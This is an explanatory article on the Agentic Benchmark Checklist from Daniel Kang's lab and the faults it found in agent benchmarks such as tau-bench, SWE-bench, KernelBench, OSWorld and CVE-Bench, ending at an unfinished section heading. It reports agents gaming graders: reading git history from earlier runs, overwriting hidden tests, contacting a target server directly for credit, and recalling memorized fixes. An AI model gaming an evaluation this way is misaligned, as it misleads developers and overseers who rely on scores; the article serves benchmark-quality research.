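# The Agentic Benchmark Checklist and the work of Daniel Kang's lab on flawed tests of AI agents

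## What makes an AI agent's test score valid, and what does the checklist ask?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a job in many steps instead of answering one question. An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of such jobs and a program that grades the results. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could, for example, break into a computer system. All of them assume that the score reflects what the agent can do. In 2025, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and colleagues tested that assumption on ten widely used benchmarks. They found faults in most of them and published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), a list of 43 yes-or-no checks for finding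 such faults.

### How an agentic benchmark works

In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 conference talk, Yuxuan Zhu gave the simple example of asking an agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Detroit on 22 August 2025, on a budget of $350. To keep the agent from buying real tickets, a benchmark supplies an environment, in this case a simulated airline with its own database of flights, customers and reservations. It also supplies tools, perhaps one function that searches for flights and another that makes a reservation. The agent searches as many times as it needs to, books a flight and tells the customer. A grader then decides whether the attempt passed. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes, often over several attempts at each, because the same model behaves differently from one run to the next.

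*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes two things a grader can check: the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Microsoft gives a similar example in presenting its test system ThinkingBox. An agent confirmed a change to a booking and the transcript looked like a success, but the field for special requests was still empty. A grader that checked only the final message might have passed the agent.

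Multiple-choice tests are much easier to grade than agentic ones. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, the model picks a letter and the grader compares it with a key. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on the ddkang Substack newsletter, attributes the extra difficulty of agentic tests to fragile simulators and the lack of an easy gold answer, meaning a reference answer to compare attempts with. The simulated airline is software that can have bugs or go out of date, and several flights may satisfy the customer. Sometimes an agent also finds a solution that the designers never thought of. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and that the grader failed the model even though its solution was better for the user than the expected one.

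Zhu, Jin and colleagues proposed the checklist in July 2025 in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Zhu and Kang work at Illinois. Their co-authors come from Stanford, Berkeley, Yale, Princeton, MIT, Oxford, Amazon, the AI evaluation group Transluce, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The final version appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It has 26 authors, one more than the preprint, because it adds Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote an earlier critique of agent evaluation.

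### Two conditions for a valid score

Anyone who uses a benchmark reasons backwards, from "the grader reported a pass" to "the agent has the skill". Zhu and colleagues split that inference in the middle, at the question whether the agent did the task, and require an exact match on each side:

- Task validity: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets.
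- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact did the task.

Task validity requires that an agent succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested, and this condition can fail in either direction. If the simulated database holds just one flight to Detroit on 22 August, an agent that cannot compare prices will book it anyway, so the task has a shortcut. If every fare that day is above $350, the task is impossible and even the best agent will fail it. The first fault raises the score, while the second lowers it.

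Graders err both ways too. If the grader searches the final message for the word "booked", an agent that books nothing and claims otherwise gets a false pass. If two flights qualify and the gold answer lists only one, an agent that picks the other gets a false fail. False fails may sound like the lesser problem, but they can be huge. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, Anthropic reports, until a researcher noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%. (Some of that jump came from a less restrictive harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so the grader does not account for all of it.)

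The two conditions can be hard to tell apart. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues introduce this as a failure of task validity but list it under outcome checks in their findings. Either classification works, because the answer depends on what counts as success. If success means an unchanged database, the task has a shortcut, but if it means looking up the ticket and telling the customer no, the grader has missed a failure. The choice determines which part of the benchmark's report loses points, but the agent's score is inflated either way.

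Some arithmetic shows how much grading errors matter. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, m the false-fail rate (the share of true successes that the grader fails) and f the false-pass rate (the share of true failures that it passes). The score s is then

s = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

With p = 0.30, m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, the formula gives s = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.41, so an agent that completes 30% of the tasks gets credit for 41%. The formula is included here to help the reader and is not part of the checklist, but the paper's worked example of good reporting uses the special case where the two error rates are equal.

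An agent with no skill (p = 0) scores f. The measured gap between any two agents shrinks to 1 − m − f of its true size, here 0.7, so grading errors make agents look more alike than they are. The error rates can differ between agents, since an agent that looks for weaknesses in the grader will have a higher f than one that just does the work. The formula covers only outcome validity and does not account for shortcuts, which inflate p itself.

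### Where the 43 checks came from

Zhu and colleagues started from what the industry was using. They went through the release posts and technical reports of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon) for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, added benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues, and arrived at 78. They then dropped everything that required neither multistep reasoning nor running commands, which removed trivia questions and short programming exercises. That left 17 agentic benchmarks. (One sentence in the appendix gives 25, but the main text and the list itself have 17.)

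They reviewed those 17 for good practice and known faults, and also drew on published critiques of individual benchmarks, advice from the software-testing literature and their own experience building benchmarks. An appendix traces almost every item to its source. The warning against tests that pass on one run and fail on the next comes from a survey of "flaky" tests in software engineering. The rule about keeping agents away from the answers is based on a good example, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and a bad one, OpenAI's freelance-programming benchmark SWE-Lancer.

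The checklist largely records problems that had already occurred in agent benchmarks by early 2025. As a result, some of the benchmarks the lab later assessed failed items that were based on their own flaws. Its authors warn that the checklist may not be exhaustive and that more capable agents may bring problems it does not cover.

A benchmark earns one point for each checklist item it satisfies and zero for each it doesn't. Its score on each part of the checklist is the average over the items that apply. The items count equally, so leaving the Python version unspecified lowers the score as much as a flaw that lets an agent pass every task.

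### Ten checks on the task

The task checks guard against shortcuts and impossible tasks. The first three concern tools. The benchmark should specify the version of every tool (T.1), keep outside services available and within their rate limits (T.2), and stop or handle the error properly if a service goes down (T.3), so that an outage isn't counted as the agent's failure. The next three concern the environment. The benchmark should clear leftover data between runs (T.4), isolate the agent from the answers (T.5) and freeze the setup, which rules out live websites (T.6). The last four concern implementation. Developers should verify the gold answers (T.7), confirm that each task is solvable (T.8), supply a program that solves every task (T.9) and leave no exploitable holes (T.10).

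Even competent teams make these mistakes. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a log of code changes, from earlier attempts. Leaving that history in place is a T.4 fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks rather than to the agents. The causes included dead search engines, CAPTCHA walls and a task that no agent could complete on the virtual machine its developers had released.

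To meet T.5, a benchmark must stop agents from reading or altering the ground truth, which includes reference solutions, hidden tests and held-out data. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without knowing the password. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports an audit of AutoLab that found 24 tasks where an agent could score without the intended capability. In 19 of them, the cause was hidden state that agents could reach or a fault in the evaluation pipeline. Several agents still completed such tasks by genuine means, but the paper treats this as evidence only about those agents on those runs, because the next agent could still exploit the flaw. This seems right, since people keep using a benchmark long after the models its designers had in mind. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies ABC to its own design,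 hides the test set from the working agent and also has a separate agent compute the score, using standard code instead of anything the working agent wrote.

Under T.9, developers should supply what the paper calls an Oracle solver. For the flight task, it could be a short script that looks up the fares, books a qualifying flight and submits the result to the grader exactly as an agent would. If the script passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Developers can meet T.8 with a person's judgment that a task is solvable, but a solver is better because they can rerun it whenever they change the environment. The solver tests only one route, though, so it would still pass if the grader rejected every other good flight or accepted any flight at all.

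T.10 is the hardest item to satisfy honestly. The printable version of the checklist, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, requires an implementation with no vulnerabilities that an agent could exploit to pass without completing the task. In practice, a "yes" means that nobody has found one yet, and the lab's own assessments give roughly that reason for a "yes". Zhu and colleagues recommend running pilot experiments and inspecting the outliers. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on the difficult ones. Anthropic has a similar rule of thumb, which is to suspect the task when a frontier model fails it in all of 100 attempts. *Automating ML for Science* also used pilot runs, first testing agents on raw code repositories and then closing the shortcuts that turned up.

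### Twenty checks on the grader

The outcome checks that apply to a benchmark depend on how it grades agents. Two apply if it uses only unit tests, and many more if it combines several grading methods.

| Grading method | Items | What the checks require |
|---|---|---|
| String matching, whole or partial | O.a.1–2 | Accept equivalent wordings; cope with redundant words |
| Substring matching | O.b.1–3 | Handle negations; resist an agent that lists every possible answer; use answers too complex to guess |
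| Language model as judge | O.c.1–2 | Show evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people; resist adversarial inputs and reward hacking |
| Unit or end-to-end tests | O.d.1–2 | Verify the tests; measure their quality with an objective metric |
| Fuzz tests | O.e.1–3 | Cover edge cases; vary data types, memory layouts and value ranges; use inputs that affect the output |
| End-to-end tests | O.f.1–2 | Exercise all relevant parts of the code; prevent flaky results |
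| State matching | O.g.1–3 | Include every successful end state; check what should stay unchanged; require end states that trivial changes cannot produce |
| Answer matching | O.h.1–2 | State the required format; make lucky guesses unlikely |
| Quality measure | O.i.1 | Use a metric that agents cannot exploit |

String matching can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. A grader that requires the exact string "$349" fails an agent that writes "349 dollars". If the grader instead looks for "349" anywhere in the reply, it passes "the fare is not $349", as well as a reply that lists every fare in the database. A language model used as a judge handles differences in wording better but makes its own mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey that takes 63 minutes. Checklist item O.c.1 therefore requires developers to measure how well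 the judge grades before they rely on it.

Tests for code are weak in a different way, since they check only what somebody thought to check. Unit tests exercise one function or class at a time, and end-to-end tests run the whole program as a user would. For both, the checklist calls for a person to verify the tests and for a supporting measure of their quality, such as coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Fuzz tests generate inputs automatically and compare the agent's code with a reference version, but they can produce thousands of inputs and still miss a bug. For example, ReLU, a function common in neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, so a broken version that always returns zero would pass a test that used only negative inputs. Checklist item O.e.3 addresses cases like this.

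Some tasks, such as training a model to predict as well as possible, have no gold answer because nobody knows the best achievable result. Benchmarks for these tasks use a quality measure, such as the agent's rank on a leaderboard of human competitors. The danger is that an agent raises its score without doing the work.

State matching suits the flight task best. The grader compares the final database with the state a successful booking would leave. Under O.g.1, it must accept any flight that meets the request. Under O.g.2, it must check more than the new reservation, in case the agent also cancelled someone else's reservation. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in services such as Slack and Google Calendar, grades by computing what changed in the environment, which should reveal that kind of damage.

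O.g.3 concerns end states that an agent could reach by accident. The correct state should involve several variables, or variables that depend on one another, so that random or trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. Booking the right flight for the right passenger on the right date easily meets that standard. A task that the agent should refuse does not, because the correct end state is the starting state. Comparing databases therefore can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket and declined from one that never started. The project site, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommends grading the process as well as the outcome. Anthropic is wary of checking for particular steps, since agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Both have a point, but for refusals only the transcript shows the difference, and a grader that ignores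 it will pass an agent that did nothing.

### Thirteen checks on the report

Some error is unavoidable when a benchmark relies on a model as judge or a finite set of tests, and the reporting checks are meant to show readers how much. The first six deal with transparency. Developers should release at least some of the tasks (R.1) and the evaluation code (R.2), and guard against contamination, the leak of tasks or solutions into training data, for instance by keeping a private test set (R.3). They should also plan updates (R.4), explain how the tasks relate to the capability they claim to measure (R.5), and make clear whether the score belongs to a model or to a whole agent framework (R.6). The next three deal with flaws. Developers should report what they did to prevent and fix them (R.7) and how the remaining ones could affect the results, both in words (R.8) and in numbers (R.9). The last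 four help readers interpret a score through confidence intervals or similar statistics (R.10), guidance on reading results from a flawed test (R.11), a non-AI baseline such as human experts (R.12), and the scores of trivial agents (R.13).

A developer could satisfy all thirteen items with a bad benchmark, as long as the report was open about its flaws. This is intentional, because the items are meant to get developers to disclose such flaws. For example, *Automating ML for Science* names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap.

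R.13, which asks for a trivial agent's score, is probably the most useful item on the checklist for the effort it takes. A trivial agent has no relevant skill, and the usual one does nothing and stops. It costs almost nothing to run, and since its true success rate should be zero, any points it gets are unearned. In the formula above, p = 0 gives s = f. A score of 41% is much weaker evidence of skill if the do-nothing agent gets 38%, as it did on τ-bench's airline tasks, than if it gets 0%.

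The result depends, however, on which trivial agent is used. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which checks its benchmark of investment-banking work against ABC, notes that an agent that does nothing scores 0 because it produces no files. Rejecting an empty folder is weak evidence that a grader works, and an agent that hands in a blank spreadsheet would be a harder test. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 6%, and an agent that simply recited all the data scored 9.6%.

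## What did the lab find in ten widely used benchmarks?

Zhu and colleagues chose ten popular open-source benchmarks from their list of 17 and assessed each against the checklist, giving a reason for every mark. When they found a fault that could distort scores, they ran experiments to try to measure the distortion. These experiments are stronger evidence than the marks, which give a rough overview and in some cases conflict with the experimental results.

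### The marks

A benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of its percentage scores on the checklist's three parts. τ-bench, for example, satisfied 10 of 10 task checks (100%), 4 of 8 outcome checks (50%) and 6 of 13 reporting checks (46.2%), for an overall score of 65.4%. Zhu and colleagues' project site lists all ten results. The figures in brackets below are the number of outcome checks that applied to each benchmark.

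| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters past machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 (1) | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 (2) | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 (2) | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | Serves airline and retail customers | 100 | 50 (8) | 46.2 | 65.4 |
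| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 80 | 66.7 (3) | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 (4) | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported software issues | 100 | 50 (2) | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | Writes database queries | 60 | 50 (4) | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | Carries out requests on websites | 40 | 50 (10) | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 (3) | 53.8 | 44.6 |

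Seven of the ten benchmarks fail task validity, seven fail outcome validity, and none meets every reporting check. Missing a single check counts as failing, so a failure can be minor. MLE-bench, for example, fails task validity only because its instructions leave out the versions of tools such as Python. By this standard, nine of the ten benchmarks, all except Cybench, fail at least one kind of validity. The lab's newsletter, ddkang, reports severe issues in eight.

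Nearly all of the ten benchmarks have weak reporting. Only MLE-bench reports any measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA reports a score for something close to a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

The averaging also gives some checks far more weight than others. MLE-bench's outcome mark depends on one check, so a "no" there would have lowered its overall mark by 33 points, while a "no" on one of WebArena's ten outcome checks lowers its overall mark by about 3 points. The table's order is therefore a poor guide to which benchmark to trust, and the individual faults are more informative.

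### Passing by doing nothing

On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes many of the tasks that call for a refusal. On some tasks, the grader also checks the agent's replies for required text, but many refusal tasks have none. Zhu and colleagues found that this agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that outputs the whole database scored 40% and 9.6%, because it also passed a few tasks where the required text was as short as "4".

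systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* gives the size of the benchmark as 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. The do-nothing agent therefore passed 19 airline tasks and 7 retail tasks, and dumping the database added one and four.

The do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks drew attention because it beat the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. That result depends on the setup, since the benchmark's own code page, *τ-bench*, lists a GPT-4o agent at 42% and one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46%. But τ-bench also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent listed, drops to 32.6% for two attempts and 22.5% for four, so the do-nothing agent would have ranked first on both.

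A working agent can do worse than an idle one if it grants a refund that it should refuse or books the wrong flight. On Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, entries for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 score 16% and 10%.

This also limits what the 38% means. Zhu and colleagues call it an overestimate of performance, which is true of the do-nothing agent. But an agent that checks the ticket before it declines deserves to pass, and the 38% doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's passes were undeserved.

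The same caution applies to the 100% figure for SWE-Lancer, which is the score an agent could get by altering the benchmark's tests instead of doing any of the jobs. This is a serious flaw, but Zhu and colleagues do not report that any model had cheated this way.

### Graders that accepted wrong work

WebArena's errors are smaller. In the journey task, its judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for a walk from MIT to Harvard and 8 for a drive to Boston's Logan airport, a total of 53 minutes when the correct total was 63. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". On other tasks, the grader checked only whether the reply contained the right answer, so an agent could pass by including a lot of irrelevant material. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, though the newsletter gives the lower figure as 1.6.

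KernelBench's fault had a much larger effect. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and in each task the agent must write a faster version of some given PyTorch code. The grader ran both versions on random inputs and compared the outputs. It varied the numbers in those inputs but never their shape (such as the number of rows and columns) or their layout in memory, so a kernel that worked only for the one shape and layout tested would pass.

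To measure the effect, the lab took three agent-written kernels for each of the basic tasks and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them. The researchers checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels that Robert Lange and colleagues had generated with an earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer. They found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

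Whether all of those kernels were wrong depends on how one reads the task. Programmers often write a kernel for one fixed shape because it runs faster, and such a kernel may be fine for its purpose. The lab's stricter reading is defensible because the agent has to reproduce the original code's behavior, and that code usually handles other shapes. The 31-point figure comes from one system's kernels and could be quite different for another agent.

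Some KernelBench tasks were also poor tests regardless of which inputs were used. One task is to compute mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel can return 1/n without reading x and always be correct, so passing the task doesn't show that the agent can program softmax.

### A grader that rejected correct work

OSWorld's fault lowered agents' scores. Many of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section use live websites, and the grader looks for particular elements in a page's code. The websites changed after OSWorld's release. One travel page, for example, dropped a label called "search-date" that the grader relied on, so an agent could do the task correctly and still fail. The lab found 13 of the 46 tasks broken in this way.

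Zhu and colleagues report that this understated the performance of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 points. That number looks suspicious because it matches the share of tasks that were broken, 13 out of 46. The understatement could be that large only if UI-TARS would have completed all 13. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by OSWorld's developers at XLANG Lab, reports that UI-TARS scored 40.0% overall on the repaired benchmark. At that rate it would have completed about 5 of the 13, for an understatement of about 11 points. The preprint has no case study for OSWorld, so readers can't check how Zhu and colleagues got their number. Most likely it is just the share of broken tasks, which is an upper limit on the understatement.

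It also applies only to the Chrome section, a qualification the newsletter omits. OSWorld has more than 360 tasks, so 13 of them account for less than 4 percentage points of the overall score.

### UTBoost and the missing tests in SWE-bench

For SWE-bench, Zhu and colleagues relied on *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares two of their authors and was presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. In it, the lab and a group in Shenzhen looked for incorrect fixes that the benchmark had accepted. SWE-bench gives an agent a software project and a problem report, and the agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the project's developers wrote. The two commonly used subsets are Lite, with 300 tasks, and Verified, with 500 tasks that human programmers had screened for OpenAI.

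An example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how a bad patch can pass the tests. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the reported problem was that it failed on missing data. The developers' test set x and y to missing in the same five rows and checked that PolyFit gave the same curve as with those rows removed.

IBM's agent SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that removes missing values from the x and y columns separately, then raises an error if the columns differ in length. In the test, both columns lose the same five rows, so the lengths match and the patch passes. But if x is 1, 2, blank, 4 and y is 2, 4, 6, 8, x is left with three values and y with four, and the user gets an error message instead of a curve. The result could be worse if the blanks fall in different rows. If x is 1, 2, blank, 4 and y is 2, blank, 6, 8, both columns are left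 with three values, so no error appears, and the code would fit a curve using the pair 2 and 6, which was never in the data.

Yu and colleagues automated the search for such cases. They gave GPT-4o the problem report, the existing tests and an outline of the project, and had it work out where new tests belonged, narrowing from files to functions to lines. It then wrote up to 61 sets of extra tests per task, most of them at settings that encourage variety, for an average of $1.60 a task. The researchers ran each new test on both the human developers' fix and the agent's patch. A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, so when the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

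The lab found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified, with 13 in both. Of the patches that had passed on those tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 were wrong in Verified.

The second problem was in SWE-bench's log parser, which works out which tests passed by reading the log that a test run prints. The parser often misread the log. In one task from the web framework Django, the entry for a test ran over two lines, and the parser recorded part of the test's description, "Regression for #9362", as its name. Repairing the parser changed the records for more than half the tasks in each subset. It exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the two problems had let 345 wrong patches pass, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The tasks in Verified had been carefully screened, but the screening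 did not address parser errors, which accounted for nearly half of the wrong patches in that subset.

Rankings changed for 18 of 44 entries on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%), but the changes in score were small. No agent lost more than 2.67 points on Lite or 1.6 on Verified. The leader on Verified, Amazon Q Developer, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up, devlo. Small corrections also changed the order of four agents that had been tied at 40.6%. UTBoost mainly casts doubt on whether a one-point lead is meaningful.

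The count of 36 is probably too low. The method needs a patch that has already passed, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had solved, which make up about a quarter of Lite and a fifth of Verified. It also used only one model to write the tests.

### Errors in the lab's own paper

In their preprint's appendix, Zhu and colleagues swap the UTBoost ranking figures, giving 40.9% for Verified and 24.4% for Lite. The main text correctly gives 24% for Verified. They also seem to have swapped the appendix's estimates of how much scores were inflated, 2.3% for Verified and 1.6% for Lite, since no agent on Verified lost as much as 2.3 points.

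The marks for τ-bench are harder to explain, because it is the paper's lead example of failed task validity but gets 10 out of 10 for task validity. The assessors counted the do-nothing problem under outcome validity, which explains part of this, but they weren't consistent. WebArena loses its point for T.10, the check for exploitable holes, because a do-nothing agent can pass some of its tasks, while τ-bench keeps that point because the assessors reported finding no vulnerabilities.

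τ-bench also got its points for correct answers and solvable tasks because its developers had described checking them by hand. Princeton's later version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. It leaves out tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or requests that had become impossible. If τ-bench lost all three points, its overall mark would drop from 65.4 to 55.4, and it would move from fourth place to seventh.

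One mark for SWE-bench Verified matters even more, because without that point the benchmark's overall mark would be 43.6, the lowest of the ten. It gets the point for verified tests, but the printed reason is that its paper does not mention any verification. The point is probably fair, because OpenAI did have programmers screen the tests. Among the smaller slips, the main text faults WebArena for not validating its judge, while the appendix gives it the point for doing so.

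These mistakes affect the marks but not the main experiments. The UIUC Kang Lab's code repository, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, has instructions for reproducing the faults in τ-bench, KernelBench, SWE-Lancer, WebArena and OSWorld.

### What developers have repaired since

UIUC Kang Lab released patches for the do-nothing problem in τ-bench and the 13 broken tasks in OSWorld, and proposed stronger protection for SWE-Lancer's tests. Other teams have since made much larger repairs to four of the benchmarks.

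OSWorld's developers did the most to repair their benchmark. They had spent over 400 hours checking tasks before the first release in April 2024, and still collected about 300 reports of problems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A team of about ten spent two months on repairs and published OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. They mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. XLANG Lab also says that people who find a fault gain nothing by reporting it, and that some alter the tasks in their own copy, which makes their scores impossible to compare with anyone else's.

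Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, repaired the benchmark's airline and retail tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. It corrected wrong expected actions and tightened the grading, crediting an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic. The announcement does not give a score for an agent that does nothing, which would have been the simplest way to show that the old problem was gone.

*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The new version requires agents to return answers in a set format and compares those structured answers instead of searching for a string, so it no longer accepts 53 when the correct answer is 63. It also no longer uses a model as a judge, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. The audit team regards the faults in the original as "normal benchmark maturation", a milder verdict than the newsletter's headline that agent benchmarks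 are broken.

KernelBench supports the milder view less well. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes repairs to tasks whose output barely depended on the input, and an option to draw random numbers from a wider range of distributions. It does not mention varying shapes or memory layouts, and the lack of that variation accounts for the 31 points. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, June 2026) still described KernelBench and similar benchmarks as testing each kernel at a fixed shape. The Stanford group acknowledges that new exploits keep appearing as it closes old ones, and it recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

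The agents in these experiments are now well out of date. When OSWorld-Verified came out, the best system completed 60.76% of its tasks, compared with about 72% for people. By 2026 Steel.dev was listing Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. XLANG Lab has since built a harder benchmark, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The new benchmark's grader checks many separate points in each task, so grading errors could now occur in many more places.

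## Does the checklist find the faults that matter?

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair their own CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. The lab had released this benchmark a few months before the checklist. Its developers already knew a lot about bad graders, so any faults the checklist exposed there would count in the checklist's favor.

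### Two bad graders in CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main repairs. One changed the grader for attacks that extract data from a database. The old grader searched the database's log for a command that such attacks use, but the command could appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass without extracting anything. The new grader requires the agent to produce data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

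Another grader checked whether anything had contacted a prohibited server. The agent was supposed to make the web application contact that server, but agents could contact it themselves and still get credit. The lab became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept passing a relatively complex task. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The flaw affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

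These percentages can't refer to the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so the nine database tasks are worth only 22.5 points, and the three tasks behind the 10% figure are worth only 7.5. Most likely, 32.5% is the drop on the nine database tasks alone, which would lower the overall score by about 7 points. Yet the paper's abstract says the checklist reduced overestimation in CVE-Bench by 33%, and its introduction adds that this is "in absolute terms". A reader would take that to mean 33 points of the overall score, which is several times too much.

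The paper and the release post also match the same flaws to different checklist items. The paper lists the log flaw under O.g.1, which requires a grader to accept every successful end state, although this grader's problem was that it accepted unsuccessful ones. The post lists it under O.g.3, which covers end states that are too easy to produce and fits better. For the server flaw, the paper credits T.9 (a program that solves every task) and the post credits T.10 (no exploitable holes). That flaw came to light when people ran agents and doubted a good result. The checklist recommends this, but they might have done it anyway, and the lab made no comparison that would show whether the checklist made a difference.

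### Full marks for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified got 10 out of 10 for task validity. Its gold patches come from real software projects, and the assessors reasoned that expert developers had verified them and that every task therefore had a solution. The UTBoost study had already shown that the benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches. In 2026, OpenAI found that they also reject many correct ones.

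OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole benchmark) had faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The true share of the benchmark could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% rate can't be applied to those tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model had trouble with.

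In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original code change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

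An assessor could hardly have learned this from the documents the checklist relies on. The checklist accepts human review as evidence that the tests are sound (O.d.1), the gold answers are correct (T.7) and the tasks are solvable (T.8). Few benchmarks have had as much human review as this one. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 tasks for faults, including overly specific tests, with three people working independently on each task. At least 82 bad tasks still got through.

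Most other checklist items would not have helped much. T.9 requires a program that solves each task, but the project's own patch contains get_annotation, so it passes. O.d.2 requires an objective measure of test quality such as coverage, but a test can have perfect coverage and still reject every solution but one. The advice that goes with T.10, to inspect tasks that agents keep failing, would have helped more, and OpenAI chose its 138 tasks in roughly this way. SWE-bench Verified got the point for T.10 because the assessors had found no vulnerabilities. A stronger version of O.d.1 would require a statement of what the review measured, for example how many correct solutions by independent programmers the tests accept.

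OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which isn't in the task description, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and check what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Overly specific tests make contamination worse, because a model that has seen the answer can supply a required name that a good programmer wouldn't know.

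The checklist did catch this problem, since SWE-bench Verified failed the check on preventing contamination (R.3). But R.3 is one of 13 reporting checks, and failing it lowers a benchmark's overall mark by only 2.6 points. OpenAI thought the problem serious enough to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

### BIRD and the arithmetic of wrong answers

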